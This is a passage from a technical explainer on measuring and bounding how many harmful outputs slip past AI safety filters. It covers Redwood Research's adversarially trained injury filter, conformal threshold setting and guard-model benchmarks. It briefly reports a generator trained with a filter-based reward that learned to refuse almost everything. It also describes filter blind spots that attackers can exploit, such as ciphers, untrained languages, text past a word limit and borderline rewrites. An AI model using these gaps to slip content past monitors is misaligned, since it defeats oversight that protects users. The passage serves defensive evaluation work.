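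The risk can also rise despite a shorter window. CDC gives US HIV risk estimates of 1 in 2,135,000 after NAT was introduced and 1 in 1,467,000 for 2007 to 2008, when more donors were becoming infected.

### Estimates and infected patients

Another check is to count the patients who catch an infection from a transfusion. These counts have come out far below the estimates.

In the UK, JPAC's figures imply that about five HBV window donations passed the tests between 2022 and 2024. Yawitch, Davison and Brailsford (2026), in *Transfusion-Transmitted Infections (TTI)*, list no confirmed HBV infections from transfusions in those years, although some chronic infections are discovered only years later. They note that the estimates are uncertain, hospitals do not use every pack, some recipients are not susceptible and some infections go unnoticed.

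CDC's report describes a Missouri man who donated blood in June 2008 and tested negative for HIV, then tested positive when he donated again in November. Investigators traced the two patients who had received his June donation. One had died of heart disease two days after the transfusion. The other, a kidney transplant patient, had HIV that was more than 99% identical to the donor's. It was the first such case reported to CDC since 2002, although the modelled risk implied about 11 infectious donations a year. CDC could not tell whether the estimates were too high or cases had gone unreported. If the man had not donated again, the blood centre would have had no positive test to prompt its investigation.

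The largest gap between estimate and observation was in South Africa. Vermeulen and colleagues estimated an HBV risk of 1 in 40,000, which implies 73 infectious donations among the 2.9 million tested over four years, but investigators found one transmission.

Immunity and unnoticed infections are the more plausible explanations for a gap this large. Before South Africa began vaccinating infants in 1995, more than 70% of the population had been exposed to HBV, so many recipients were probably immune or already infected. Chance does not explain the gap. If the one transmission found were the only one that occurred, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 1 in 620,000, still 15 times lower than the estimate. An error in the infectious dose does not explain it either. The unit that infected the patient contained about 32 virus particles. Even if that were the typical dose needed, the window would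 shrink from 14.5 days to 6.6, and the estimate would still be about 30 times the observed rate.

JPAC warns that its values do not represent the risk of transmission. The values refer to infectious donations that pass the tests, while hospitals count patients whose infections were noticed and traced. The NAT results are a better test of the model because they are also counts of donations.

### When the cause is wrong or incomplete

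The formula covers only misses caused by the window, but tests also miss HBV for another important reason. In an occult infection, a donor carries the virus long-term at levels that can fall below the test's limit. *Likelihood of transfusion associated HBV infection* (Harvala, 2021) put the risk from these donors in England at 3.1 per million donations, almost three times JPAC's latest figure for the window, which does not include them.

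In 2022 the UK added an antibody test to catch such donors. The same year, laboratories confirmed the country's first HBV transmission from an occult infection, according to *Number of recipients with confirmed/probable transfusion transmitted infections (TTI)*, a page from SHOT, the UK's transfusion safety scheme. The infection had passed to two patients in 2021. Yawitch and colleagues' table lists no other confirmed HBV transmission for transfusions since 2012, and the window model would not have predicted this one.

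The formula also needs a measured window. For hepatitis E, Harvala, Reynolds and colleagues found no published value, so they used expert opinion and tried both 7 and 14 days (*Fulminant Transfusion-Associated Hepatitis E Virus Infection Despite Screening*, 2022). With a 7-day window, the yearly risk for whole blood in England ranged from about 23 to 46 per million donations, and a 14-day window doubled it. JPAC does not routinely publish an estimate for hepatitis E, partly because the window's length is so uncertain.

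Counting seroconverters can also underestimate incidence, because a short HBV infection may begin and clear between two donations. Nine UK repeat donors seroconverted for HBV from 2022 to 2024, the same number as for HIV, but JPAC reports an incidence of 1.10 per 100,000 for HBV and 0.39 for HIV.

Finally, when people donate may depend on when they were infected. Somebody worried about a recent exposure might donate to get a free test, which would put more donations in the window. AABB's *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025) describes how the US monitors for this. So far the trend is reassuring. The estimated HIV window risk fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million donations between 2017 and 2023, even though the US shortened its waiting period after risky exposures from 12 months to 3, according to *Current advances in 2025*.

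### What a filter's window would be

For a safety filter, the counterpart of the window is a known class of input on which the filter is blind. Suppose a filter reads only the first 3,000 words of each output. It will release any output whose harmful part comes later. Other candidates include languages missing from the filter's training data and text written in a cipher. If the classes do not overlap, their contributions add up to a minimum for the pass-through rate:

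πβ ≥ Σ hⱼmⱼ

Here hⱼ is the share of all outputs that are harmful and belong to class j, and mⱼ is the share of those that the filter releases. The sum is only a minimum because the list may omit some causes. In the earlier example of a million outputs, the word limit might account for 20 of the 50 harmful outputs released, and the calculation would leave out the other 30.

Testers can measure mⱼ by writing harmful examples of each class and running the filter on them. Measuring hⱼ is much harder. Blood services can measure incidence because most infections eventually become detectable, so testing a later donation from the same donor reveals the earlier miss. Rerunning the filter on a harmful output it scored as safe gives the same score, so it doesn't reveal the miss.

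An operator could copy some of the blood services' methods. The UK keeps a sample of every donation for at least three years, and an operator could store outputs and run a better filter on them later. As with NAT, this would count the harmful outputs that the old filter missed and the new one catches, but not those that both miss. The operator could also reread the earlier conversations of any user the filter catches, although this would reveal nothing about users it never catches.

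Even with good counts, an estimate of this kind would soon go out of date. Researchers can measure HBV's growth rate in the blood once and use it for years. They have not established a comparably stable cause for a filter's misses, and retraining the filter can create or remove blind spots. For example, Llama Guard 3 has very different miss rates on curated violations and planted instructions, and no known mechanism predicts its miss rate on a third kind of input.

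Attackers can also change hⱼ deliberately. Test-seeking donors might shift the timing of a few donations, but once many attackers learn that a filter can't read a cipher, text in that cipher could go from almost none of the harmful traffic to most of it within days.

If the minimum, which counts only the harm from known blind spots, is already more than the operator can accept, the operator can conclude that the filter is inadequate and doesn't need to label tens of thousands of released outputs to show it.

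## Redwood Research's filter for violent story text

A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, labelled outputs on that scale. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a filter that a certain kind of text would essentially never get through. They deliberately chose a simple task, in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth that must not describe anyone being injured. Injury stood in for a catastrophe. People can easily recognise it, but no program can check for it definitively.

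The generator had 2.7 billion parameters, and the filter model had 304 million. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a cut or a bruise and was either new or worse than the opening had suggested. Illness and death counted too.

The team trained four versions of the filter, each on 166,210 labelled snippets made up of an opening and its continuation. The baseline version used only ordinary story text. The other three replaced some of that text with snippets designed to fool the filter. The second version included examples that contractors wrote by hand, the third added GPT-3 paraphrases of those examples, and the fourth added examples that contractors rewrote with a tool that suggested which words to change.

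### A threshold set by quality

Ziegler and his colleagues set the filter's threshold by capping the loss of quality, though an operator could also cap false alarms. Contractors compared pairs of continuations of the same opening, all from the unfiltered generator, and chose the better one. A tie counted as half a win for each. The researchers could then calculate how often the continuations scoring below any given threshold would win. A rate of 50% meant that filtering did no harm to quality. If no continuation of an opening scored below the threshold, that opening counted as zero.

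They then chose the strictest threshold at which the 95% lower confidence bound on this rate stayed above 48%. The four filters' thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021. A direct check on 5,000 openings estimated the final filter's quality at 49.4%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points.

At that threshold the final filter blocked 24.5% of harmless continuations. When it blocked one, the system drew another, up to 100 times, until one passed. False alarms therefore did less damage than they would in a chatbot, which would be close to useless if it refused a quarter of all harmless requests. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan 2022), Ziegler called quality a better-motivated measure than the false-alarm rate and agreed that it is more closely connected to the generator's task. He also granted that a story can continue in many acceptable ways, and guessed that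 such a strict threshold would hurt performance much more on a task with fewer acceptable outputs.

A quality budget fixes what the filter may cost. It places no limit on the miss rate, which the operator still has to measure.

### Two misses in 100,000

For the test, the team drew 100,033 new snippets at random. Two people labelled each snippet and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious snippets, a base rate of 2.4%. Each of the four filters missed two or three of them. The results for the final filter follow, with the harmless counts calculated from its false-alarm rate.

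| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injurious | 2,445 | 2 | 2,447 |
| Harmless | about 23,900 | about 73,700 | 97,586 |

The residual rate is 2 in 73,700, or 2.7 per 100,000, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.3 to 9.8 per 100,000. The pass-through rate is lower, at 2.0 per 100,000, because this filter blocks so much of the generator's output. Even at the top of the interval, injurious text was about 250 times rarer after filtering than in the generator's raw output.

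The test could not show which filter was best. One version missed three injurious snippets and the others missed two, and the exact interval for three misses (0.9 to 12.3 per 100,000) covers nearly the same range as the interval for two. Comparing the filters snippet by snippet does not help either. The final filter and the version with three misses both missed the same snippet. They differed on three others, of which the final filter caught two and the other version caught one. This is the most even split possible with three snippets, so it is no evidence of a difference. Even a 3 to 0 split would occur one time in four between equally good filters.

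If the disputed snippets kept splitting 2 to 1, the team would have needed about 70 of them for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At the rate they turned up, finding that many would have required labelling about 2.3 million snippets.

With so few misses, the labels become a large source of doubt. The two labellers disagreed on 391 snippets, almost 200 times the number the final filter missed. They had no "unsure" option because of a miscommunication with the labelling company. Between them, the four filters missed only four different snippets, and Ziegler and colleagues judged just one of these clearly injurious. The final filter caught that one. Of the two snippets it missed, one mentions that somebody had looked unwell, and the other hints that a character had died in a past life. Relabelling both as harmless would leave the final filter with no misses, and the rule of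 three would then give an upper bound of 4.1 per 100,000.

These figures also apply only to one kind of story. The generator was trained on the alphabetically first part of a fan-fiction archive, so it produced a disproportionate amount of text about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler acknowledged in the interview that the test might therefore cover only a narrow range of injuries.

### Looking for failures on purpose

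Random snippets are a poor measure of how well the filter catches text written to get past it, so the team timed contractors trying to write such text. With the rewriting tool, they took an average of 13 minutes to get a description of an injury past the baseline filter and 26 minutes to get one past the final filter. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Training on attacks roughly doubled the time needed for each success but made no measurable difference on random text.

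In its blog post on the project, Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the baseline filter by random sampling would take 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of that thousandfold difference comes from searching for failures deliberately, since the tool only cut the search time from 20 minutes to 13.

Neither figure is enough to estimate the rate of harmful outputs that would pass the filter under attack, because that rate would depend on how many people attack the system, how long they persist and whether they share what works.

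Redwood Research later added a note to the post calling its tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". The team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. After publication, one of the researchers had spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation with an unmistakable, fatal injury. The filter scored it at 0.10%, well below the threshold.

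The researchers thought the training examples were partly to blame. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. The easiest way to do that was to write something borderline, so the training data included few flagrant cases. The filter had not learned to catch the borderline cases well either. At a cutoff of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, though most were injurious.

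### Regenerating instead of withholding

The random test had another flaw, which the team noticed only after collecting the labels. When the filter blocked a continuation, the system generated another, which changes the residual rate. The test scored only one continuation per opening, as if the system withheld whatever the filter blocked.

To see why, let π(x), β(x) and α(x) be the base rate, miss rate and false-alarm rate for a single prompt x. The filter releases any one output for that prompt with probability

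a(x) = π(x)β(x) + (1 − π(x))(1 − α(x))

and a released output is harmful with probability

ρ(x) = π(x)β(x) / a(x)

Suppose first that the system withholds blocked outputs. A prompt whose outputs the filter usually blocks then contributes little to the released text. Writing E for the average over prompts, the overall residual rate is

ρ = E[a(x)ρ(x)] / E[a(x)]

Now suppose the system regenerates until something passes. For a given prompt, a harmful output gets out on the first try with probability πβ, on the second with probability (1 − a)πβ, on the third with probability (1 − a)²πβ, and so on. These add up to πβ/a, which is ρ(x) again. But every prompt now produces exactly one released output, so every prompt counts equally:

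ρ = E[ρ(x)]

Regeneration leaves each prompt's residual rate unchanged but gives difficult prompts more weight than withholding does. The overall rate under regeneration minus the rate under withholding is −Cov(a(x), ρ(x)) / E[a(x)], so regeneration raises the overall rate whenever prompts with more blocked outputs tend to have higher residual rates.

Take two equally common types of prompt. One always leads to harmless outputs, which the filter never blocks. The other has a base rate of 50%, a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. For 1,000 prompts of each type, the expected numbers are:

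| | Withholding | Regenerating |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs generated | 2,000 | 4,922 |
| Outputs released | 1,255 | 2,000 |
| Harmful outputs released | 5 | 19.6 |
| Residual rate | 0.40% | 0.98% |

Both columns use the same filter and generator. Across both types of prompt, the base rate is 25%, the miss rate is 1% and the false-alarm rate is 16.7%. With these values, the usual formula for the residual rate gives 0.40%, which is correct for withholding but less than half the true figure for regenerating. Regenerating nearly quadruples the number of harmful outputs that reach users, because it answers all the difficult prompts that would end in a refusal under withholding.

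Redwood's filters blocked about a quarter of random snippets but 50% to 60% of the continuations proposed during regeneration, because difficult openings produced many more proposals than easy ones.

Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this without new labels. They generated 100 more continuations for each relevant opening, used the share that passed as an estimate of a(x), and gave each released snippet a weight of 1/a(x). If one in five of an opening's continuations pass, that opening is five times too rare among the released snippets, so each of its snippets gets a weight of five. Ziegler told Filan that labelling regenerated text directly would have taken four times as many labels, since each of the four filters would have released different text.

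The correction was small. For the final filter, the estimated residual rate under regeneration was 2.2 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 0 to 5.6. This interval is probably too narrow, as the researchers warn. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing data to see how much an estimate varies, so it can't account for kinds of misses that the data do not contain. The weights ran from 1 to 100, and one more miss with a weight of 100 would have added about 100 per 100,000, which is about 45 times the original estimate.

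Other evidence suggests that retries do tend to favour errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests for those problems. When they assigned a penalty to each wrong program released, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing, and could be zero for weak models.

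An operator can therefore limit retries and withhold the output once they run out. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance of releasing a correct answer within N tries. The counterpart for a harmful output is

ρ(x) · (1 − (1 − a(x))ᴺ)

In the two-prompt example, allowing one retry gives a residual rate of 0.60%, and allowing four gives 0.85%. Redwood allowed 100 tries, so the limit mattered only for openings where almost nothing passed the filter.

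The formula assumes each try is a fresh draw from the same generator. *SafeSpec* (2026) describes a method that breaks this assumption. When a step of an answer gets a low safety score, the system goes back to an earlier step, adds an instruction to reconsider the user's intent, samples several continuations and keeps the one with the best score. If the instruction works, the base rate is lower on the second try than on the first. But choosing the best score also favours any harmful text that the classifier confidently rates as safe.

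### Checkers that vote

A better filter can lower a prompt's own residual rate, which regeneration can't do. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) built a filter from n copies of a language model. Each copy votes on the output, and the system regenerates if k or more disapprove. The copies sample their answers at random, so they can disagree.

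If the votes are independent, the formula for a factory lot's chance of passing acceptance sampling also gives an output's chance of passing. The n checkers correspond to the sampled items, the acceptance number is k − 1, and the defect rate is the chance that a checker disapproves.

The test case was a customer-service chatbot with a secret password and one attack prompt that often made it leak the password. With only one prompt, there is no averaging across prompts, so withholding and regenerating give the same residual rate. In a sample of 50 responses, 11 leaked something. The checkers approved the leaking responses 18.4% of the time and the others 95.3% of the time. With six checkers and k = 4, the formula gives a miss rate of 8.0%, almost no false alarms and a residual rate of 2.2%. A more cautious estimate of the residual rate, which used a separate approval rate for each of the 50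 responses, was 4.2%.

Watts and Sokol then ran the system until it had accepted 1,000 responses, of which 32 (3.2%) were unsafe. The exact 95% interval is about 2.2% to 4.5%, so both predictions look reasonable. But the system also rejected 137 responses, 136 of them correctly, so the chatbot had produced 168 unsafe responses and the checkers had missed 19% of them, more than twice the predicted 8.0%. The simpler estimate came close only because the chatbot also produced unsafe responses less often than expected, 15% of the time instead of 22%.

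The method's main attraction is that, in the simpler model, each tenfold reduction in the residual rate adds a fixed amount to the cost. Watts and Sokol calculate that reducing the rate to one unsafe output in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as running the chatbot with no checkers, or about 160 times as much under the cautious model.

Both extrapolations are valid only if no leak would fool practically every checker. Eleven leaked responses are too few to establish that. If one leak in five fooled every checker, a sample of 11 would still contain no such leak 9% of the time. Reaching one in a trillion would require leaks of that kind to be rarer than one in 100 billion.

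Checkers miss some of the same errors on other tasks. Iyengar studied eight language-model judges grading answers to mathematics problems and found that, for a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the judges accepted the answer. Taking a majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate by a quarter. As the number of votes grows, the miss rate under majority voting approaches the share of bad outputs that most judges accept, which more votes cannot reduce. A stricter rule, such as rejecting on a single disapproval, would catch more bad outputs but block more good ones, and would still miss any bad output that every judge approves.

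### Training the generator to suit the filter

Redwood worked only on the filter and left its generator unchanged. Developers often train the generator instead, so that the filter blocks it less. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this pushes outputs to just below the filter's threshold, where a filter makes most of its mistakes.

Their argument needs three assumptions. As the score t rises, releasing an output becomes no more useful and blocking it becomes no less useful. The threshold τ is also optimal, so at τ the two choices are equally good. It follows that an output scoring exactly τ is the worst the system can get. Anything lower is at least as good to release, and anything higher is at least as good to block. Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards the generator for staying away from the threshold:

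R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a separate model's score for helpfulness and 0.5 is the threshold. A plainly harmful output earns as much from the second term as a plainly harmless one, because the filter can be relied on to block it.

Ball and Haupt trained four generators with this reward and had GPT-4.1 judge the outputs that passed the filter. They counted blocked outputs as perfectly harmless but unhelpful. The average harmfulness score fell for all four generators, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Helpfulness rose significantly for two and did not change significantly for the other two.

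The method worked less well with weak components. Without the helpfulness term, the smallest generator learned to refuse almost everything. When Ball and Haupt replaced the filter with a smaller one, harmfulness still fell, but the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10. One variant rewarded openly harmful answers to harmful prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them, but it made three of the four systems more harmful.

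The reward would also need adjusting for a filter as strict as Redwood's. With a threshold of 0.002, a perfectly safe output could receive at most 0.002 from the second term, while a blatantly harmful one could receive 0.998.

Ball and Haupt acknowledge the more basic risk that the filter is confidently wrong about some type of harm. Such text lies far from the threshold, so the training may produce more of it. The filter's scores would then look cleaner while its miss rate rose. An operator who retrains the generator this way therefore has to measure π, β and α again on the new outputs.

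## Choosing a threshold from labelled data with a stated guarantee

Redwood Research set its filter's threshold by story quality, and Anthropic set the thresholds of its Constitutional Classifiers by refusal rate. With either method, the operator learns the miss rate only after setting the threshold. An operator can also first choose the highest error rate it will accept, then use labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below that limit.

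Schirmer and colleagues did this with guard models that check a reply while the language model is still writing it. At each step, the guard model estimates the probability that the text so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a fixed threshold or, equivalently, the first time a harm score, equal to 1 minus the probability, exceeds a threshold τ. A conversation sets off the alarm if its highest harm score exceeds τ, so each labelled conversation supplies one example with that score.

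### Control on average

Conformal risk control keeps an error rate within a limit ε on average over calibration sets. For the miss rate, it takes three steps:

1. Score n harmful examples from outside the classifier's training data.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the examples that score at or below it. The filter would miss these. Call their number k.
3. Use the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

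The added 1 counts the next, unseen harmful output as a miss. With 199 harmful examples and a limit of 5%, the rule allows nine misses, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. The threshold goes just below the tenth-lowest score. The filter misses a new harmful output only if it scores below that tenth example, which would put it among the lowest ten of the 199 examples and the new output combined. If these 200 outputs are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a miss is 10 in 200.

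To limit false alarms instead, the operator scores harmless examples, counts those above each threshold and takes the lowest threshold that satisfies the same inequality.

### Control with high probability

The 5% bound holds only on average over calibration sets. With nine misses allowed among 199 examples, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for 46% of those sets.

The second procedure keeps the same steps but replaces (k + 1)/(n + 1) with an upper confidence bound on the miss rate. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also covers partial errors. When the filter simply catches or misses each example, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is enough. The operator then allows the largest k for which

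Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

With 199 examples and both ε and δ set to 5%, the sum is 2.7% at four misses and 6.4% at five, so the rule allows four. The threshold drops to just below the fifth-lowest score, and the miss rate averages 2.5%.

Trying many thresholds on the same examples does not weaken this guarantee, because the miss rate never falls as the threshold rises. Every threshold whose true miss rate is too high misses at least as many calibration examples as the lowest such threshold. The rule can therefore choose one of these thresholds only if it would also accept the lowest, which happens with probability at most δ.

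Neyman–Pearson classification uses the same calculation, usually to cap false alarms and then minimise misses. The operator sorts the harmless examples by score and uses one of those scores as the threshold. With 1,000 examples, a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate and 95% confidence, the threshold is the 996th-lowest score, which leaves four examples above it. Cutting off the top 1% would leave ten examples above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate would exceed the limit about 58% of the time.

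### What the monitors caught

Schirmer and colleagues tested both procedures on two sets of harmful conversations, with a limit on false alarms. The first, Anthropic's Red Teaming data, contains conversations in which people try to get a model to misbehave, and Llama Guard scored them. The second, FineHarm, contains single exchanges, scored by a small model trained on FineHarm's training set to detect harm word by word.

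False alarms stayed within the limit on both sets. On FineHarm the monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies, but on the Red Teaming data the share they caught levelled off below 80%. A more complex monitor, which models how scores develop over a conversation, caught the most on the Red Teaming data but raised its alarms later.

Neither experiment limited the miss rate, which is usually what a safety filter's operator cares about most. Schirmer and colleagues limited it only for mathematics problems, where a wrong answer counted as unsafe. The miss rate stayed within its limit there too, but the false-alarm rate was high when the limit was low.

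### Why bad scores cost detections

These guarantees, like the blocking decisions, depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 would shrink the threshold by the same factor, and the filter would block the same outputs.

By contrast, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows that better calibration can leave decisions unchanged. It tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators, and all were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant fitted to labelled data, reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of their verdicts or rankings by confidence. Before scaling, OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest calibration error, yet it missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other model.

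Miscalibration reduces detections when it ranks harmful outputs below harmless ones. For example, a classifier might be overconfident that text in one language is safe, and so rank harmful text in that language below harmless text in another. To catch the harmful text, the operator has to lower the threshold, which also blocks the harmless text. Even a classifier that assigns scores at random can meet a 5% limit on misses, but only by blocking about 95% of all outputs.

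On the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms to about 30% and found that a model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of one generator's wrong answers. Using the generator's own word probabilities instead caught about 50%.

Scores that pile up at the extremes also lead to missed detections, because the operator cannot place a threshold between tied outputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before its verdict and whose scores are practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

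### Limiting harmful actions

*CORA*, the safeguard for phone agents, uses conformal risk control to limit actions that are both harmful and executed. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the system executes the action only if the score is at or below the threshold. The rule picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of harmful actions in the calibration set that the system would execute. The formula is the same as before, but n now counts all proposed actions, harmful and harmless. The rule therefore bounds the pass-through rate, πβ. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, bound the same kind of rate for factual errors, counting answers that are both wrong and acted upon.

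A limit on the pass-through rate can be met without filtering if harmful outputs are rare enough. One of the paper's tests used 1,075 calibration examples and a limit of 5%, which allows the system to execute up to 52 harmful actions in that set. If the set had contained only 52 harmful actions, the rule would have let the system execute everything. In the earlier example of a million outputs, where 0.1% are harmful, a 1% limit would be met with the filter switched off.

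Limiting the residual rate is harder, because a stricter threshold can raise it. The filter in that example releases 989,060 outputs, 50 of them harmful, or about 1 in 20,000. Suppose 20 of those 50 have very low scores, and a much stricter threshold releases only 200,000 outputs, of which these 20 are the only harmful ones. The pass-through rate falls from 50 to 20 per million, but the residual rate doubles to 1 in 10,000.

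The proof behind conformal risk control does not cover the rate of harmful outputs among those released. It relies on comparing a new example with a fixed group of n others, but the group of released outputs changes with the threshold. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also notes that the method bounds only a "non-selective expected loss".

Learn-then-Test is a more general method that can handle this. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and the operator may use only the thresholds where the test rejects it. The method corrects for the number of tests and works even when the error rate rises and falls as the threshold changes, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

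*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order. The procedure starts at the strictest threshold, tests the error rate among the examples that threshold would release, and moves to looser thresholds until a test fails. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

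When harm is rare, a search that starts at a very strict threshold can fail its first test. Such a threshold might release only 20 calibration examples, and even if all 20 are harmless, the exact 95% bound on the residual rate is 14%, which is too high to pass. The search then ends before it reaches thresholds with enough data. The operator can avoid this by starting at a threshold that releases enough examples, provided the choice uses only the examples' scores and not their labels.

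Kotte also derives the minimum share of outputs that even a perfect filter must block, which is (π − ρ)/(1 − ρ) when the base rate π is above the target residual rate ρ. The paper's main tasks, such as extracting names from text, had such high error rates that this minimum was often severe. For example, a system with an average error rate of 46% and a target of 10% must withhold at least 40% of its answers. For a safety filter with a base rate of 0.1% and a target of 1 in 100,000, the minimum is only 0.099%, and the main obstacle is the number of labels.

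### Labels for 1 in 100,000

The table gives the fewest labels that can support a limit of 1 in 100,000, assuming the filter releases none of the harmful examples. The last three rows use 95% confidence.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, on average | 99,999 |
| Exact bound | 299,572 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | about 861,000 |
| Hoeffding bound | about 18 billion |

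The first row follows from the rule because, even with k = 0, the left side is 1/(n + 1), which is at most 1 in 100,000 only if n is at least 99,999. The exact bound is the rule of three. Kotte tests the other two, which also work for partial errors. The Hoeffding bound does not use the low variance of rare errors, so it needs labels in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Labels for the pass-through rate come from outputs chosen at random before filtering, while the residual rate counts only labels on outputs that the filter would release. For either rate, the operator can try to reach zero errors by lowering the threshold until the filter blocks every harmful example, but the filter will then block more harmless outputs too. At one minute per label, 300,000 labels take 5,000 hours.

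### A cheaper bound from two factors

The pass-through rate is the product of the base rate and the miss rate, so an operator can bound each separately and multiply the bounds. This needs far fewer labels than bounding the pass-through rate directly, because neither factor has to be as small as the product.

To bound the miss rate, the operator collects 299 harmful examples and sets the threshold below all their scores. The miss rate is then below 1% with 95% confidence, by the exact formula behind the rule of three.

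*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example and describes this as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data. The guarantee is weaker for new data. With 100 harmful examples, as in the paper's evaluation, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3.0%.

A threshold below every score depends only on the lowest one, so a single mislabelled or unusual example could force the filter to block a large share of harmless traffic. With 473 examples, the operator can allow one miss and still keep the bound at 1%.

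To bound the base rate, the operator labels a random sample of unfiltered outputs. Both bounds must hold at once, so their error probabilities have to add up to no more than δ. For 95% confidence overall, each can have an error probability of 2.5%.

In the million-output example, a random sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten harmful ones, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.184% on the base rate. For the product of this bound and the bound on the miss rate to be 1 in 100,000, the miss rate must be shown to be below 0.54%. That takes about 680 harmful examples, all caught by the filter. The total is about 10,700 labels instead of 300,000. Dividing the product by the share of outputs released, which the operator can count without labels, gives a bound on the residual rate.

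*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) uses the same product for AI agents that call tools. The first factor is how often attackers target a given part of a tool call, and the second is how often a targeted part gets through with the attacker's value. A bound on the second factor remains valid if the frequency of attacks changes.

This approach reduces labelling only if the harmful examples come from somewhere other than ordinary traffic, such as public benchmarks or paid testers. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 299 harmful examples in ordinary traffic means labelling about 299,000 random outputs. Outputs that the filter has already blocked are the easiest to collect, but they include none of the harmful outputs it misses.

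### Whether the harmful examples are typical

The bound on the miss rate is valid only if the labelled harmful examples resemble the harmful outputs the filter will screen. Evidence from existing guard models suggests that this assumption is unreliable.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts. Recall ranged from 84% for a Qwen guard model with 4 billion parameters to 16% for a small hate-speech classifier. The Qwen model caught all 103 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. If those requests were typical, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 2.9%. But it missed 70 of 154 requests (45%) from StrongREJECT, another collection of requests that a model should refuse.

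Other models had different weaknesses. WildGuard caught everything in both of those collections but missed a third of the toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of web text. Across all 14 models, average recall was 78% for suicide and self-harm and 43% for threats.

A bound on the miss rate can fail if even a few harmful outputs differ from the calibration examples. Suppose that 90% of harmful outputs resemble the calibration examples, with a miss rate of 1%, and the other 10% resemble those from StrongREJECT, with a miss rate of 45%. The overall miss rate is then 5.4%, more than five times the 1% limit.

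The study's recall figures also depend on its labels. All its harmless prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, where prompts were labelled harmful or not by an automatic toxicity score. The Qwen model flagged 46% of the prompts labelled harmless. The researchers counted the model's middle category, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have cut the model's recall from 84% to 47%. They tested only prompts, so the figures are not miss rates for a filter on outputs.

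Hu's more balanced benchmark draws on seven datasets, six of which were suitable for comparing dedicated guard models. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* attributes Llama Guard 3's higher miss rate on planted instructions to a similar gap in coverage, because rules about harmful content only partly cover violations of an agent's instructions.

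High average scores do not rule out such gaps. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared current guard models on nine benchmarks, and the best had a mean F1 score of 84.9%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored between 82.9% and 84.5%, depending on how the researchers mapped its labels.

One remedy is to calibrate each known kind of harm separately, which takes 299 examples per kind for a 1% bound. Rahman and colleagues do this for the parts of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment or the text of an email. They show that a limit on the average failure rate can allow a much higher rate in a rare part. If recipients and similar targets make up 12% of all parts, a 1% limit on the average permits a failure rate of about 8% for them. For passwords and other credentials, they had only about 91 examples across all six models, enough for a bound of about 3%. They had to pool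 credentials with other high-risk parts to reach 1%, so that guarantee covers the group and not credentials alone.

### Frozen thresholds under changed conditions

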